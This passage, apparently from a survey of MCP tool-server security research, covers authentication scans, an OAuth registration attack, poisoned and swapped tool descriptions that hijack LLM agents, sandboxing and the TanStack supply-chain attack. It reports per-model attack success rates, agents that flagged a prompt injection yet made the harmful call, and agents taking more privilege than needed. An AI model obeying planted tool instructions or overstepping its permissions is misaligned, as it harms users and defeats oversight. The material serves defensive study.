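Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, for text typical of MCP, such as the names of its standard requests. They found 28,715 candidate addresses. They then used a script to send each one the opening request of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 live servers that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 by hand and found one that wasn't a real MCP server.

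| Login required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

A static token or key is a fixed secret, much like a password, that an operator hands out in advance.

For the servers in the first row, the default limit and the elevated privilege are the same. How much that matters depends on what the servers offer. The researchers examined a random sample of open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. One was a company's customer database. Its owner had meant it for internal use but had forgotten to require a login, so anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

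*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by Wiz, which sells cloud security, gives a rough idea of how often exposed servers respond to anonymous callers. About 70% of the exposed servers in its data listed their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when called, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance. Wiz acknowledges that many operators allow anonymous access on purpose.

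### From 2,428 OAuth servers to 119

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well the OAuth logins worked. Their method needed servers that let a new client sign itself up automatically, which is called dynamic client registration. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised it. The researchers then removed:

- 387 duplicates, such as several copies of one service
- 32 servers that turned out to require no login
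- 573 that they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, 207 that failed to connect or run, and 50 that didn't support registration after all
- 7 that completed the login without any action by a user

All of the remaining 119 servers had at least one flaw. The reported total is 325 flaws, although the counts for the separate types add up to 335. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, let anyone register a client with any return address. In 81 servers, a client could skip or weaken the one-time secret that stops a thief from using a stolen login code. In 72, the consent page didn't show the user where the code would go.

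These results don't show that every OAuth server is flawed. The 119 tested servers are 5% of the OAuth servers in the scan, and all of them had the feature that turned out to cause the most problems. Servers behind strict company controls, which are probably among the better protected, were not tested.

### Registering a client to steal a login

One of the affected servers let coding agents look up error reports from a company's applications. An attack on it would go as follows:

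1. The attacker registers a new client and gives the attacker's own website as the address for login codes. The server issues a valid client ID without checking who is asking.
2. The attacker builds a login link that contains this ID and address, and persuades a user of the service to click it.
3. The user sees the genuine login page, logs in and approves.
4. The server sends the code to the registered address, which is the attacker's website.
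5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then use the server as if they were the user.

The one-time secret does not stop this attack, because the attacker started the login and so chose the secret. All of the server's checks pass, since the client ID is registered, the return address matches the registration, and a real user has approved. But registration established nothing about the client. The calendar attack in the MCP documentation, in which a second client gets past the consent page, also begins with this kind of registration.

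Zhou and colleagues recommend that operators accept only return addresses that match an approved list, or switch to the newer method in which a client publishes its details at a web address. They tested the full attack only in a controlled environment and did not take over anyone's account.

### A second scan with a much higher figure

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 380 of the 414 servers it tested (91.8%) had no OAuth. Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered candidates from eleven sources, including directories of MCP servers, public logs of web certificates and code-sharing sites. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers, and a test program then called tools on 414 of them.

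A server without OAuth may still require a static key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is therefore 69.55%, the sum of the first two rows in their table, and the gap between the studies is 22 percentage points instead of 51.

The way Padilla chose servers probably accounts for much of the rest. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed the opening exchange, and didn't test those that answered with an authentication error. Servers with properly configured logins tend to refuse strangers during that exchange, so the sample over-represents open servers. Even so, in the one scan for which Padilla counted them, only 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a caller use tools without any credential, well below the 40.55% in the study that sounds less alarming. The two groups may also have counted slightly different things, since some servers show their tools to anyone but require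 a key to run them.

Padilla also counted 687 shell tools, which run commands on the server's own machine, and describes them as available without access control. The count is based on tool names and descriptions, such as "bash_execute", and the tests sent only harmless commands. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a Censys scan from April 2026, also reports the number 687, but as the number of services offering control of a system, out of 12,520. In that scan, only about 90 servers had tools with names like "run_command". The match may be a coincidence, but somebody should repeat Padilla's count before anyone relies on it.

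Censys, a company that maps the internet, could count only servers that show their tools to anyone who connects, so its count leaves out servers that require authentication to see them. It did not run any of the tools, and it suspects that many of the servers are hobby projects. One server, called "prod-corp-mcp-server", appeared to show many API keys, but it was most likely bait for attackers or a made-up test.

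The lowest figure comes from a small study. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) tried 179 addresses from two public directories, using data that the paper dates to June 2025. Only 76 could be reached, and 63 of those required a login. The hosting company Smithery ran 56 of the 76 and put its own login in front of the servers it hosted, so 53 of those 56 required one. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required a login.

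| Study | Servers that could enter the count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers found through two search engines | 41% required no login |
| Padilla | Servers that completed the opening exchange | 92% had no OAuth, and 23% needed no credential in one scan |
| Censys | Servers that list their tools to a stranger | All open |
| Sohail | Reachable addresses from two directories | 9% open, 83% behind a login, the rest failed to connect |

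Sohail can't rule out that careful developers prefer Smithery. Still, the difference suggests that a hosting company can bring in authentication much faster than thousands of developers acting separately. That would make it easier to introduce a handshake rule for services that unknown agents contact.

The number of exposed servers has also grown. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* found 1,467 without a login or encryption, up from 492 in July 2025. Later counts are far higher, but they come from other scanners, and part of the increase is due to better searching.

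### Registers of servers that move and vanish

Between Padilla's scans of 21 and 24 July, 193 of the 464 confirmed servers (41.6%) disappeared. Padilla attributes this to temporary test servers, restarts on free hosting and developers' laptops going offline, so some may have come back later. The servers that Padilla rated as critical risks disappeared less often (9 of 41, or 22%).

If a company keeps a register of tool servers it has already checked and identifies them by network address, many entries may stop working within days. On shared hosting, someone else might later get an old address, and the register would then list their server as already checked. Padilla also concludes that a network location does not reliably identify a server.

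The company could instead use names from the official MCP registry, where anyone can publish a server, but a server can change while keeping its name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) used an August 2026 copy of the registry to compare successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About half (51.1%) had changed their description, software packages or address. In 40.6%, something changed while the identifiers stayed the same, such as the description. 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name, and clients that had already installed them got no notice through MCP.

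Most of those moves are presumably innocent, since operators do change hosting providers. But a company whose register stores only names can't tell such a move from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it can't be used to detect changes to the tools themselves. A signing key would be a better identifier, since an operator can keep it when the server moves, but according to Kraishan, signing is largely absent from the MCP ecosystem. The company would also have to store a hash of each approved definition, because the key's owner can still change the tool.

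Most entries change less often than these figures suggest. Kraishan's 51.1% applies only to servers with several versions, and comes to about a fifth of the whole registry. Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed 19,099 servers for 89 days. Only 8.6% changed their descriptions in that time, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that have changed before misses too many changes. A better policy is to tie each approval to the exact content and to recheck everything at intervals.

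The registry also grows quickly. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. If checking one server took two hours, keeping up with the growth would occupy about 68 people working 40 hours a week. A company needs to check only the servers its staff want to use, but a public register covering every server would need a large staff or an automatic test.

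### One caller's permission used by another

A server can verify one caller correctly and then serve the next one on the strength of that check. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. They looked for it in the source code of 6,137 open-source MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and didn't contact any servers in use. Their program works in three stages:

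1. It finds the code that runs when an agent calls each tool.
2. It follows every path from there to a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a command, and looks for a check that applies to this particular call.
3. If there is a check but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server on the researchers' own computer and calls the tool, to see whether it runs without a fresh authorization.

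On 100 projects that the researchers had examined by hand, the program's recall for authorization was 90 to 92%, with 4 to 5% false positives.

It classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. That figure includes servers that never check any caller, so it is higher than the share that reuse one caller's permission for another. The paper's breakdown by category adds up to 1,279 servers with no check, 242 that check once and reuse the result, and 1,639 with checks that are partial or depend on what the server has in memory. Some servers are in more than one group. The clear cases of reuse are therefore about 4% of all the servers, and an unknown number of the 1,639 also reuse permission.

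A server for the workplace chat program Slack is a clear example of how a tool server can become a confused deputy. When it starts, it logs in to Slack with a powerful token. Suppose a team puts it on the office network so that an assistant can summarise a channel. If another agent on the network then asks the server to read a different channel or post a message, the server does so with the same token. Slack receives a valid request from a program it recognises, so the other agent gets access without stealing a password.

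The attacker must be able to reach the server. Many of these projects are meant to run on one person's computer and serve a single host application, where assuming a single caller is mostly reasonable. That assumption fails when somebody puts the same code on a network without adding a login for each caller.

Users can't avoid the problem by choosing popular software. Of the projects with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, 35% counted as secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer.

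### Little evidence about clients checking servers

Almost all of these measurements concern servers that fail to check their clients. Zhou and colleagues assume that the server is honest. Their results help the owner of a customer database, but a user about to give a contract to an unknown document converter learns almost nothing about the converter from its login requirement.

Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the registry and tried to start each one once, and 195 completed the opening exchange. The 2,766 tools they offered had no serious formatting errors, but 58.8% of the tools had no annotations indicating whether they change or delete data. For those tools, a client would have to use MCP's cautious defaults.

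Padilla's program searched tool descriptions for hidden instructions and listed each server's tools a second time, after about 30 seconds or a tool call, to see whether the definitions had changed. It flagged 47 of the 414 servers for tool poisoning. Padilla hasn't measured how many of those are false alarms, and the second listing would miss a server that waits a week to change its definitions.

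A login can make a tool harder to check. Sohail ran a scanner that found nothing wrong with the seven open servers but couldn't inspect the 63 behind a login, because it had no accounts there. Sohail suggests a public log of signed tool descriptions, so a client could examine a tool before joining the service. The log would also make later changes visible, although a dishonest developer could still publish a false description.

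None of these studies measured how often client programs verify a signature or compare a tool's definition with the approved one, so the evidence covers only the server's side of a mutual handshake reasonably well.

### How many tools would fall to the default limit today

How many tools would fail depends on what the handshake has to prove. If it only has to prove that the two programs can work together, nearly every server that starts would pass, so the rule would protect nobody.

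A moderate standard would require the server to prove its web address through an ordinary encrypted connection and the client to log in through OAuth. Tools that run only on the user's computer don't use this login, so they would fail. Of the 24,135 servers that Afsar counted in August, 13,228 could be used remotely. Applying the rates from Zhou and colleagues to those gives these estimates:

| What counts as a successful handshake | Servers that could pass | Share held at the default limit |
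|---|---|---|
| The client presents a static key or logs in through OAuth | About 7,860 | 67% |
| The client logs in through OAuth | About 4,030 | 83% |
| The same, plus a signed statement of who made the tool and what it does | Unknown, probably very few | Probably well over 90% |

These figures are rough because they apply rates from servers found by search engines to a registry with a different mix of servers. The registry also contains many entries that don't work. In Afsar's sample, 37.5% of the local servers never started, and leaving out the same share of the registry's local entries would lower the 83% to about 80%. The table counts an unused server the same as one that handles thousands of requests a day, and none of these studies measured how much traffic goes to servers with a login.

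Four in five is a fair estimate of the failure rate under the moderate standard. At about that rate, the handshake stops being worthwhile in the earlier example with 1,000 tools. There, the handshake prevented 796,000 dollars of harm, and each honest tool that failed it cost the company 1,000 dollars in lost usefulness. If 83% of the 990 honest tools fail, instead of half, the lost usefulness comes to about 822,000 dollars, and the company would do slightly better without a handshake.

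That result depends heavily on the assumed $1,000 per tool. A tool that looks up the weather is just as useful at the default limit, because it doesn't need confidential documents or permission to send email. If only one honest tool in ten needs elevated privilege, the lost usefulness drops to about $82,000, and the handshake saves the company more than $700,000.

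## Experiments with malicious tools and restricted privileges

In the example with 1,000 tools, every malicious tool with full privilege did its full harm, and a good default limit prevented nearly all of it. Several research groups tested assumptions like these in 2025 and 2026. Some connected agents to hostile tools, and others ran tools under restrictions and recorded which attacks still worked.

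### Poisoned tools that the agent never calls

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a test from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. For each attack, they added one poisoned tool whose description contained an instruction to the model, then gave the agent an ordinary request, such as creating a file. They counted the attack as a success if the agent used one of the server's legitimate tools for the attacker's purpose, such as reading a private key, and as a failure if the agent called the poisoned tool itself.

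In the successful attacks, as in the Trail of Bits demonstration, the poisoned tool never ran, so blocking calls to it would not have stopped them.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. The most effective attacks changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases.

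More capable models were often easier to fool, apparently because they follow instructions more carefully. Qwen3-32B was fooled 23.7% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 58.5% of the time with it on.

### The same attacks with working tools

Wang and colleagues recorded only which calls each model chose to make. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, also ran the tools. In July 2026, they connected each agent to two MCP servers at once, a legitimate one with five tools for files and web requests and a malicious one. They planted a secret in the agent's folder and monitored a web address that stood in for the attacker's. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents.

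Excluding errors and skipped runs, 2,113 of 9,215 attacks (22.9%) succeeded, but "success" covers quite different outcomes. In 255 runs, or 2.8% of all attacks, the secret reached the monitored address. In another 487, the agent contacted the address without sending the secret. Only the legitimate server's web tools could reach that address, so in all these cases the attack went through a trusted tool.

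In most of the other successful attacks, the agent passed the attacker's address to one of the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call. A real attacker's tool would have kept whatever the agent gave it, so the theft rate would probably be higher than 2.8%.

The results varied enormously between models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
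| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The frameworks mattered much less. Nine of the twelve fell between 23.4% and 26.1%, and no framework inspected tool descriptions. Two did better by accident. Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which ruled out 14 of the attacks, and AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed.

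Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious wording before the model reads them. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine merely directed the model to a neighbouring tool, as harmless descriptions often do.

The researchers sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain, Microsoft and the maintainers of MCP's software development kit all left the vetting of servers to others. The maintainers said that hosts should review tool calls, LangChain said that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged, and Microsoft said that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.

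### Do newer models resist better?

Anthropic's newer models were less vulnerable than its older ones. All three from its latest generation in the test stayed below 2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were at 14.5% and 12.5%. But Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will make its agents safer.

Success rates from different studies aren't comparable either, because the studies used different attacks and counted success differently. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in the 2025 test and 3.6% of the time in the July 2026 one. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) still found the 2025 pattern in older models, with the five most capable carrying out the malicious instruction in over 89% of cases. Agents in that study also gave less scrutiny to instructions from familiar tools than to those from new ones. This is a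 problem for the handshake rule, because a verified tool that somebody later takes over would get less scrutiny from the model as well as more privilege.

The best scores need qualification. The 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 excludes at least 68 runs in which the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model answered, so those runs caused no harm but also completed no work. Ten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, and in four of them the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. A host therefore can't rely on the model's warnings alone to tell whether an attack failed.

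All 45 attacks also drew on published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, whereas a determined attacker would look for new ones. In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated that search against the model GLM-4.6, refining a malicious tool's description and then its outputs according to how the agent reacted. The agent called the malicious tool 93.6% of the time on average, and attacks aimed at theft, damage or false conclusions succeeded 74.4% of the time. The newer GLM-5 had a rate of 24.3% against the fixed list in July. The gap is only suggestive because the models and measures differ, but attackers can usually test their attacks on the model they intend to fool.

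A model that resists malicious instructions is still useful, and it is often the only defence in place against a poisoned tool description. But it is a poor default limit, because how well it resists depends on what the attacker writes.

### Tools that change after approval

Researchers have done less testing on tools that change after approval. Acharya and Gupta compared three sets of security tests for MCP and marked only one as covering such changes, and only in part.

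The clearest experiment uses WebMCP, a newer protocol that lets a website offer tools to an agent in the browser. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker controls one of the outside scripts a web page loads, such as an advertisement. The script either removes a legitimate tool and registers a malicious one under the same name, or registers the malicious one before the legitimate one. The agent then sends its data to the malicious tool.

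The two methods succeeded in an average of 94% and 100% of runs across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The more advanced models were no less vulnerable, presumably because a tool with the expected name shows few signs of an attack. When the attacker instead left the real tools alone and added one with a misleading description, the attack succeeded in 59% of runs on average, and in 38% with Claude.

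The swaps were easier for the user to notice. Agents finished the original task in only 17 or 18% of those runs, compared with 81% when the attacker used a misleading description.

The timing of a swap seems to matter, but the results conflict. In a separate test, swaps made before the agent started always worked, and swaps made after it had fetched its list of tools never did. In the main experiment, however, one of the two methods made the swap after the agent had started and mostly succeeded. If the timing result holds up, a host could check its tools at the start of a session and then keep the list fixed.

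Lee and colleagues also tested the read-only label by itself. They added a malicious tool with a neutral description, and no agent used it. When they labeled the tool read-only, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs with GPT-5.4 and in all runs with the other two models. MCP's maintainers say client programs should not trust such labels from unknown servers, but the client usually passes the label to a model that hasn't been given this warning.

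An honest update can also widen what a tool may do. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, an MCP server with a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. One release added an option to choose which command interpreter runs them. Every old call still worked, so the update looked harmless, but a rule written for one interpreter's commands no longer determined what could run. The researchers examined eight client programs and scanners and found none that would ask the user again after a change like this, though they couldn't tell for two of them.

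They then staged attacks that used such new freedoms. They replaced the model with a script that always obeyed the attacker, so the test measures the client's checks, not how often a real model would comply. A client that accepted every update let all the attacks through, while one that asked again after any change to a tool's inputs blocked all but one. In that attack, the server changed its behaviour without changing the tool's definition, and none of the rules tested blocked it.

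Detecting that kind of change requires testing what the tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that repeats recorded requests and compares the new answers with the old ones. Seven tools had begun to answer differently although their servers still reported the same version. Using 416 test calls, the check refused four of 59 tools, including three of those seven. A malicious server might also recognise the test requests and return genuine answers to them.

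### How AgentBound restricts a server

In Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), *AgentBound*, the researchers describe a system that gives each MCP server its own limit. A server starts with no privileges. It comes with a manifest, a short file that declares what the server needs, and an enforcement layer blocks everything else. The design borrows from Android, where an app declares the permissions it may ask for. It works in four steps:

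1. The manifest lists capabilities from a fixed vocabulary of fewer than 20, such as reading files, running commands or connecting to the network.
2. The user makes each capability specific. "Read files" becomes one folder, and "connect to the network" becomes one web address. If somebody tries to add a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, the system stops.
3. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment in which it can see only the approved folders and settings.
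4. A firewall in the container blocks all connections except those to the approved addresses.

Developers don't have to change their servers, and nobody has to trust the manifest or establish who wrote the server. The manifest is a form of capability negotiation, but the container limits the server to what the manifest declares. A server that leaves network access out of its manifest doesn't get it, and one that lists too much gets only what the user approves.

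The container downloads and installs the server's software before the firewall rules take effect, so code that runs during installation could presumably send out any file in a folder the container can already access.

Like other forms of confinement, AgentBound works only for servers on the user's own machine.

### How accurate the manifests were

Few developers have written manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models generate them from each server's code and documentation. GPT-5 mini wrote five drafts per server and GPT-5 merged them. They did this for 296 popular servers, then repeated it with Android's permission list for comparison, at a total cost of about $99.

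The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers and asked whether the manifests were correct. About three-quarters never replied. Developers accepted 17 manifests, rejected four and were still discussing four more. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is apparently 17 out of the 21 they accepted or rejected. That sample is small, and the developers who replied may not be typical.

In a second, more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 decisions (96.5%) about whether a server needed a capability, and they were identical for 28 servers. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out a capability that the handwritten one included, which makes a tool fail until somebody corrects the manifest. In the other six, the generated manifest would have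 allowed more than necessary, which is more dangerous.

The capabilities are broad. Of the 296 servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. A server with both can read a file and send it over the network. The manifest therefore provides little protection until the user picks which folder the server can read and which address it can contact.

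### Which attacks AgentBound stopped

For a first test, Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that steals the user's private login key. Without restrictions, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. When AgentBound also restricted its file access, it couldn't read the key.

In a test with 14 malicious servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight, failed to stop five and had mixed results with one that combined several attacks.

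| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A maps server secretly sends requests to the attacker's address | Stopped | The firewall allows only the real maps address |
| A tool changes its description after the third call and asks for secret keys | Stopped | The files with the keys are outside the approved folders |
| A tool runs commands or opens files beyond its purpose | Stopped | The manifest doesn't allow them |
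| A clock tool's description tells the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments | Not stopped | The agent makes the payment with another, legitimate tool |
| A request abuses a flaw in a server's database code | Not stopped | The server needs the database to work |

The second row covers a change made after approval. AgentBound didn't detect the change but still stopped it, because its limit didn't depend on the earlier, outdated check.

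The clock tool did nothing forbidden, because it only supplied a description, as the poisoned tools in the 2025 test did. The agent then used a payment tool that had permission to make payments. AgentBound would probably stop an agent from reading a private key through a legitimate file server, because that server would be confined to one folder. But it wouldn't detect a changed email recipient, which was the most successful kind of attack in 2025. Preventing that requires a limit on the payment or email tool, such as a list of approved recipients.

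### The cost of restriction

AgentBound added little delay. Servers took about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start, and each operation afterwards took less than a millisecond longer. Bühler and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete under the restrictions, so their results don't show how much less useful the restrictions make an agent.

Others have measured some of the interruptions that restriction would cause. Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 real MCP servers, 604 releases in all, and counted how often different rules would ask a user to approve an existing tool again:

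| When the client asks again | Repeat approvals | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the inputs or description | 2,004 | Changed behaviour with the same definition |
| Any change to the inputs | 1,197 | The same, and poisoned descriptions |
| Only if the inputs allow something new | 645 | The same, and poisoned descriptions |
| Only if old calls would stop working | 617 | All of these, and updates that widen what a tool may do |

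The third rule is clearly better than the fourth. With 28 more questions, it caught all six of the real updates that the researchers replayed, including the one to Desktop Commander, while the fourth caught none. It also requires half as many questions as the second rule. But poisoned descriptions were the main danger in the experiments with live models, and only the first rule, which requires the most questions, would detect a new poisoned description.

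The number of repeat approvals under the third rule depended heavily on whose server it was. The official example servers needed 40 over 337 updates, or about one for every eight updates. The third-party servers needed 605 over 228 updates, or nearly three per update. A client could group these into one question per update, but the researchers judged that only about 76 of the updates that kept old calls working had widened something important, such as where data goes. Most of the 645 approvals would therefore concern changes that hardly matter.

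Refusing outright blocks more tool use. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) paired 269 tools that can destroy data with 41 open-source host programs. With default settings, the tool would run without approval in 74.9% of the pairs. If every tool used MCP's elicitation feature to ask the user to confirm, and refused to act without an answer, none would run unapproved, but 79.4% of the pairs would end in a refusal because most of the hosts don't show the question.

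As with old USB devices that can't authenticate, the restriction would mostly break things until both sides support it.

### Elastic least privilege

A default limit hinders an agent less if the agent can get a little more privilege when it needs it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a system in which permissions widen and narrow with the task.

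Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store code in repositories. The user logs in with a common type of token that covers everything the user can reach. This gives the assistant about 40 tools that work in all of those repositories, including 16 that can write. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would be safe, but the next task might be to fix a program, which requires write access.

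Under elastic least privilege, the agent holds a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a short time, within an outer limit set by the owner, called the envelope. Borrowing uses up a budget that slowly refills, but holding the baseline permissions does not. Some combinations are forbidden however much budget remains. The obvious example is Meta's rule against combining untrusted input, private data and an outside channel in one session.

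The cost per minute is:

cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each borrowed permission has a weight w, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and grows if the agent keeps asking. The factor s is 1.5 if the session already has one of Meta's three properties and 3 if it has two, and the system does not allow the third.

Suppose the agent has to repair a program in a public repository. Anyone can post an issue there, so the session starts with untrusted input and s is 1.5. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the repository opens an outside channel, which raises s to 3, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. This rate rises to 14 because the agent has asked for permissions twice. If the agent reads for six minutes, writes for six more and then gives both permissions back, it uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 ×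 14 = 93 units. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

In a second case, the agent reads an issue with a planted instruction to publish private code, as in Willison's GitHub example. The agent borrows read access to one private repository after another. The system refuses to let it write publicly, because the session already has the other two properties. With each repository, the agent uses its budget faster, and the rate rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The budget can't cover a ninth repository, so the system puts the remaining requests to the owner as one question. The budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. It still can't write publicly, since it may retain what it read.

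These figures come from a short simulation with numbers chosen to illustrate the design. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested it with a live agent, so they have no measured rates of prevented attacks or completed tasks. They do show that, whatever the agent does, its borrowing stays within a bound:

borrowed weight × time ≤ starting budget + refill + extra credit approved by the owner

The bound holds only if every route to the user's data goes through the system. If a tool keeps an old token of its own, the agent can bypass the budget. The bound also depends on someone correctly labeling which tools handle private data or reach the outside world.

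Agents may not respond to prices as the designers hope. Parkinson and colleagues cite an earlier test with 544 scenarios, in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. The budget would still limit such an agent, but the agent might use it up before finishing the work.

### Two levels or several on the same task

The handshake rule has two levels, D and E. The GitHub repair can be run under three arrangements, assuming a user with 50 repositories and a default that allows reading public issues:

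| Step | Two levels, with E covering all 50 repositories | Two levels, with E covering one repository | Graduated permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Default is enough | Default is enough | Baseline is enough |
| Study the code for six minutes | Read and write everywhere | Read and write in this repository | Read this repository |
| Write the repair for six minutes | The same | The same | Write access added |
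| Finish | Return to the default | Return to the default | Return to the baseline |
| If the issue tells the agent to publish private code | The agent can do it | The agent can't read the private code | The agent can read some private code but can't publish it |

All three arrangements let the agent finish the repair, but they differ in how much damage a hijacked agent could do. A rough measure is the number of repositories the agent can write to multiplied by the number of minutes it has write access. The first arrangement gives 50 × 12 = 600, the second 1 × 12 = 12 and the third 1 × 6 = 6. Restricting E to one repository reduces the exposure by 98%, and adding a separate step for writing halves what is left.

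The graduated scheme protects less against theft than limiting the agent to a single repository. Its envelope included the private repositories, so the hijacked agent in the simulation could read eight of them, while an agent limited to one repository couldn't have read any. The graduated scheme is more useful when the work keeps changing, because the agent can move to another repository without a new token from the user.

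By this arithmetic, graduated permissions do better than a two-level scheme with a broad upper level, but most of the gain comes from narrowing that level to the task. AgentBound's results fit this. It has no graduated levels, and it stopped the malicious maps server because the user had approved only one web address. A company that already has a two-level scheme could start by replacing account-wide tokens with tokens for one repository.

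## Incidents in which verified software or known agents caused harm

Keeping the upper level of access narrow matters most when a peer passes the handshake and does harm anyway. Researchers have staged such cases in the lab, and several have happened outside it. In May 2026, attackers published malicious software with genuine signatures from a well-known project's build system. A month later, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government website.

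### Malicious packages with valid attestations

JavaScript developers, including many who write MCP servers, download packages of ready-made code from a public registry called npm. An attacker who steals a developer's login can upload a malicious version of that developer's package. To make such uploads easier to spot, npm supports provenance attestations, which are signed statements of the build system, source repository and workflow (the series of automated steps) that produced a package.

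On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web-development tools. The uploads took six minutes, according to the personal blog AutoDoc Security Notes, and every one had a valid attestation. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls them the first malicious npm packages with valid attestations under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing the way software is built. The framework's own project, SLSA (2026), describes the attack as follows:

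1. The attacker copied TanStack's repository, added malicious code and proposed it as a change. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the trusted repository's privileges.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of components that TanStack's release workflow would later reuse.
3. When the release workflow ran, the altered files read a token from the machine's memory. The token identifies the workflow to other services.
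4. With the token, the attacker's code obtained valid signatures and published the packages directly to npm.

The malware, a worm that spread by itself, reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

The attestations named the right builder, repository and workflow, because TanStack's real release workflow was running when the packages went out. A company that accepted TanStack packages only from that workflow would have accepted these too. Malicious firmware can fool USB authentication in much the same way, by passing false descriptors to a device's genuine signing circuit.

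An attestation of this kind proves which build process made a package, but not that the developers meant to run everything in the build or that the source code is harmless. The attacker didn't need to change TanStack's official source code, so a reviewer who read all of it would presumably have found nothing wrong.

Several reports said that the packages had SLSA level 3 attestations, which the SLSA project disputes. Attestations from npm meet level 2, which ties a package to its repository and build system. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't alter a cache that another build uses or read the signing credentials. The project says a platform that met level 3 would have blocked this attack. It has an interest in saying so, but the steps above do depend on the shared cache and the exposed token. Level 3 still wouldn't show that the source was benign. Developers on GitHub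 reach it by using a shared workflow, so they also have to trust whoever controls that workflow not to misuse it.

Simpler limits would also have helped. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's own tests had detected a problem, but the attacker's code had already used the token. An alarm for packages published during a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes. SLSA also recommends independent rebuilders, who build the same source on their own machines and so would not have used the altered cache. Developers could have limited the damage further by installing new packages in a sandbox with no passwords or tokens.

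Attestations are still worth checking. The attackers who compromised Axios, another npm package, uploaded the malicious versions by hand with a stolen token. Those versions lacked the attestation that genuine Axios releases had, so AutoDoc Security Notes argues that checking for it could have caught them.

### An email tool that changed in an update

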